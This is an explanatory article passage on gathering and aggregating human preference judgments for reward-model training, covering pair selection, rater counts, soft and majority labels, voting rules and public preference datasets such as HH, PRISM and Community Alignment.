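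Those percentages assume that Swiss InfoGain used 2,500 comparisons, the limit given for the second test, rather than 550. The larger number is also more plausible. If the simulated raters were as noisy as the paper says, and ignoring ties, 550 comparisons could not produce a correlation above about 0.89, even with perfectly chosen pairs. With 2,500, the maximum is about 0.97. Swiss InfoGain would save about half the work of judging every pair once if it used 2,500 comparisons, instead of eight ninths.

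The Bradley–Terry baseline was also weak when there were few comparisons. Its fitting procedure took only 20 small steps from equal scores, so with a few hundred comparisons the scores would still have been far from their best values.

The raters in the simulation were all simulated and shared the same hidden values. The method also requires a pause after each round to calculate new pairs. It is better suited to large pools, such as leaderboards, than to a prompt with four outputs, which has only six possible pairs.

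### Which outputs to put in front of raters

Even carefully chosen pairs cannot reveal a preference for a kind of answer that is missing from the pool. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. Almost all of the models' answers in English were secular and favoured self-expression. A set of four answers sampled from a model in the usual way included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time.

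Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers also trained models towards each set of values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat the originals only about half the time, even when the samples came from all 21 models. Those fine-tuned on the more varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the test shows that a model can learn these preferences from varied answers, but it doesn't show how well a model would learn them from people.

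Showing raters more than two outputs at once can also save time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), experts compared groups of short videos of simulated robots, which produced 86.7% more preferences than comparing pairs. The gain would probably be smaller for long written answers, because people can't take in several of them at a glance as they can with short videos.

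### One rater or several?

With a fixed budget, each extra opinion on one pair means one fewer new pair. Suppose that a rater gives the majority's answer 73% of the time, that raters answer independently, and that all pairs are equally difficult. A majority of three raters then matches the wider majority with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=0.82$$

and a majority of five does so 87% of the time. The table shows how a developer could spend 30,000 answers. The last column gives the standard error for a general tendency, such as how often the majority prefers the longer answer, after correcting for the known error rate and assuming that the true figure is near 50%.

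| Raters per pair | Pairs | Labels that match the majority | Wrong labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 73% | 8,100 | 0.63 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 82% | about 1,790 | 0.78 points |
| 5 | 6,000 | 87% | about 750 | 0.86 points |

Collecting one rating per pair produces the most wrong labels but still gives the best estimate of a tendency shared across pairs, because random errors average out over the larger number of pairs. A reward model learns mostly from such tendencies, so rating many pairs once each is better for training it. Several raters per pair are better when individual labels matter, as in a test set, or when the developer wants to measure disagreement.

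Asking a third rater only when the first two disagree gives the same majority labels as asking three raters every time. This takes 2.39 answers per pair on average instead of 3, so the same budget covers about 12,500 pairs instead of 10,000. However, the vote shares are no longer comparable, because a pair that stops at 2–0 might have ended 2–1.

The estimated benefit of extra raters depends heavily on the assumption that all pairs are equally difficult. For InstructGPT's raters, the 73% figure holds only if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Extra raters would then add nothing, because one is enough for the unanimous pairs and no number can settle the others. If all pairs are equally controversial, one rater matches the majority 84% of the time, three raters 93% and five 97%.

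Answers may not be independent either. If all the raters come from one pool and follow the same instructions, they may share a bias that the wider population lacks, and adding more raters from that pool would not remove it.

### Turning answers into labels

The same answers can produce quite different training data. In the table, a letter shows which output the label favours, and a dash means the pair gets no label.

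| Method | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's ranking, split into pairs | A | A | – | B | – | – |
| All three rankings, split into pairs | A, B | A, A | A, A | B | B | C |
| Majority label | – | A | A | B | B | C |
| Soft label (share for the first output) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Aggregated ranking, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D | A | A | A | B | B | C |
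| Only pairs backed by most of the three raters | – | A | A | – | – | – |

With a single rater, the labels depend on who happened to get the prompt. Rater 3's ranking would have favoured B over A.

A *soft label* is the share of votes that an output received. If that share is q and the score difference is d, the loss for the pair is

$$-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss on a pair's soft label is the average loss over its individual votes. Soft labels and separate votes therefore have the same target for each pair, and differ only in that separate votes give more weight to pairs with more raters.

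Vote shares are imprecise when there are few raters. If 73% of people prefer an output, the share among three raters has a standard error of 26 percentage points, and among ten raters it is still 14 points. In the running example, the soft labels make B's single vote over C look as decisive as A's two votes. Adding one imaginary vote to each side prevents this. A 2–0 result then becomes 75%, a 1–0 result becomes 67%, and a tie stays at 50%.

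Majority labels exaggerate how strongly people prefer one output over another. Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs on which 73% of people prefer the first output, with three raters per pair. The first output then gets 82% of the majority labels, and a model that fits them learns a score difference of 1.52 instead of the correct 0.99. With five raters per pair, the difference is larger still. A developer who believes each pair should follow the majority may accept this, but the scores no longer reflect how strongly opinion leans one way.

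Leaving out undecided pairs avoids forcing a choice between A and B, but it also discards the evidence that they are close, which a soft label of 50% would keep. The strictest rule in the table counts each missing rater as a possible vote against a label and keeps only two labels, A over C and A over D. The same two hold in every completion under Borda.

A developer can also leave pairs with clear labels out of the training set. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected labelled pairs by difficulty, as measured by DPO's implicit scores. Training on the selected pairs beat training on the full dataset in 88% of cases. This saves computing time but no rater time, since raters had already judged every pair.

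The form of the question matters too. Suppose each rater sees all the outputs for a prompt and picks only a favourite, and the developer records it as better than each of the others. If s_x is the share of raters who pick output x, the pair x–y has x ahead in a share s_x/(s_x + s_y) of its labels. With a separate score for each output, the Bradley–Terry model fits this exactly by setting

$$r_x=\log s_x$$

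If annotators report only their favourite output, training ranks outputs by their number of first places, which is plurality voting. Splitting complete rankings into pairs gives the Borda order instead. For the 23 voters in the first section's table, Y would score highest if only favourites were collected, and Z would score highest with complete rankings.

### Combining a jury's rankings before training

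Conitzer and colleagues propose making the choice of voting rule explicit. Their proposal has three steps:

1. A jury of several people ranks the same outputs.
2. A voting rule of the developer's choice combines their rankings into one collective ranking.
3. The developer splits the collective ranking into pairs and trains the reward model on them as usual.

The rule used in the second step can reverse the label for every pair. Conitzer and colleagues apply three rules to the same rankings from the 23 voters. Borda gives Z ≻ Y ≻ X, single transferable vote gives the reverse, X ≻ Y ≻ Z, and ranked pairs gives Y ≻ Z ≻ X.

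If evaluators give ratings instead of rankings, how the ratings are combined also affects how honestly evaluators answer. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a response that one evaluator rates 3 out of 10 and two others rate 6. The first evaluator can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3, but the median stays at 6.

Under this proposal, a jury of five needs five times as many rankings per prompt, which is the trade-off in the previous table. Many voting rules also become impossible to compute if each juror ranks only some of the outputs. For example, if each juror ranked four of nine outputs, Borda and ranked pairs would still work, but single transferable vote would not.

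A collective ranking also doesn't show how close the result was. In the running example, A's estimated Borda total is 0.75 points higher than B's and 7.5 points higher than D's, but converting the ranking to pairs gives both comparisons equal weight. It also labels A as better than B, even though the two raters who compared them disagreed. The developer could keep the margins as soft labels, but would then no longer be training on a ranking.

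In a second version of the proposal, the developer trains a model to predict each person's ratings from that person's characteristics. The model then rates outputs on behalf of a simulated group that represents everyone the system affects, and a rule combines those ratings into a reward. This version needs no jury for each prompt, but it depends on how well the model predicts the ratings of people who never gave any. Conitzer and colleagues present both versions as research ideas and test neither.

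### What public datasets record

Many of these methods require a record of who made each judgment, or several people's judgments of the same outputs. Older public datasets often lack one or both. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares its dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones: Anthropic's HH, which covers helpful and harmless answers, and PRISM, which focuses on conversations about values.

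| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Raters per prompt | Separate data for each rater? | Median comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1 | No | Unknown |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 | Yes | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Yes | 67 |

HH averages about 1,470 comparisons per rater, so a few people's tastes may have shaped much of it, and nobody can check this from the public data. PRISM can be used to study individual raters, but not to combine several raters' votes on the same prompt.

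Community Alignment used opening prompts that the researchers wrote and gave to many raters, for overlap, and prompts that raters wrote themselves, for breadth. Each time, raters chose one of four outputs. The shared prompts account for at least 25,820 choices. The dataset does not combine these choices, so developers can apply their own rule. Because raters picked only a favourite, the data support a plurality vote among the four outputs but not a Borda count. The researchers say Community Alignment is the first preference dataset in which many people judged the same prompts, apart from one that focused on safety.

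Two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English. The paper on the dataset identifies only one other public multilingual dataset of human preferences, OpenAssistant (2023), which is mostly in English and Spanish.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains 40,476 items covering general requests (46.0%), code (21.9%), multilingual requests (19.9%) and science and engineering (12.2%). Specialists judged all but the general items. Raters saw two responses and graded how much better one was, from slightly to much better. A developer could turn these grades into soft labels, but they partly reflect which company employed the raters. One company's staff judged the multilingual items and tended to give hedged grades, while another's judged the rest and gave stronger ones. The dataset's creators suspect that the companies trained their raters differently. If so,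 a model trained on the unadjusted grades would learn smaller differences between answers in Italian than between answers in English.

One AI judge labelled all the pairs in the datasets that Melikidze and colleagues released in 2026. The datasets can show which pairs are useful for training, but they contain no human answers, so they can't show how people disagree.
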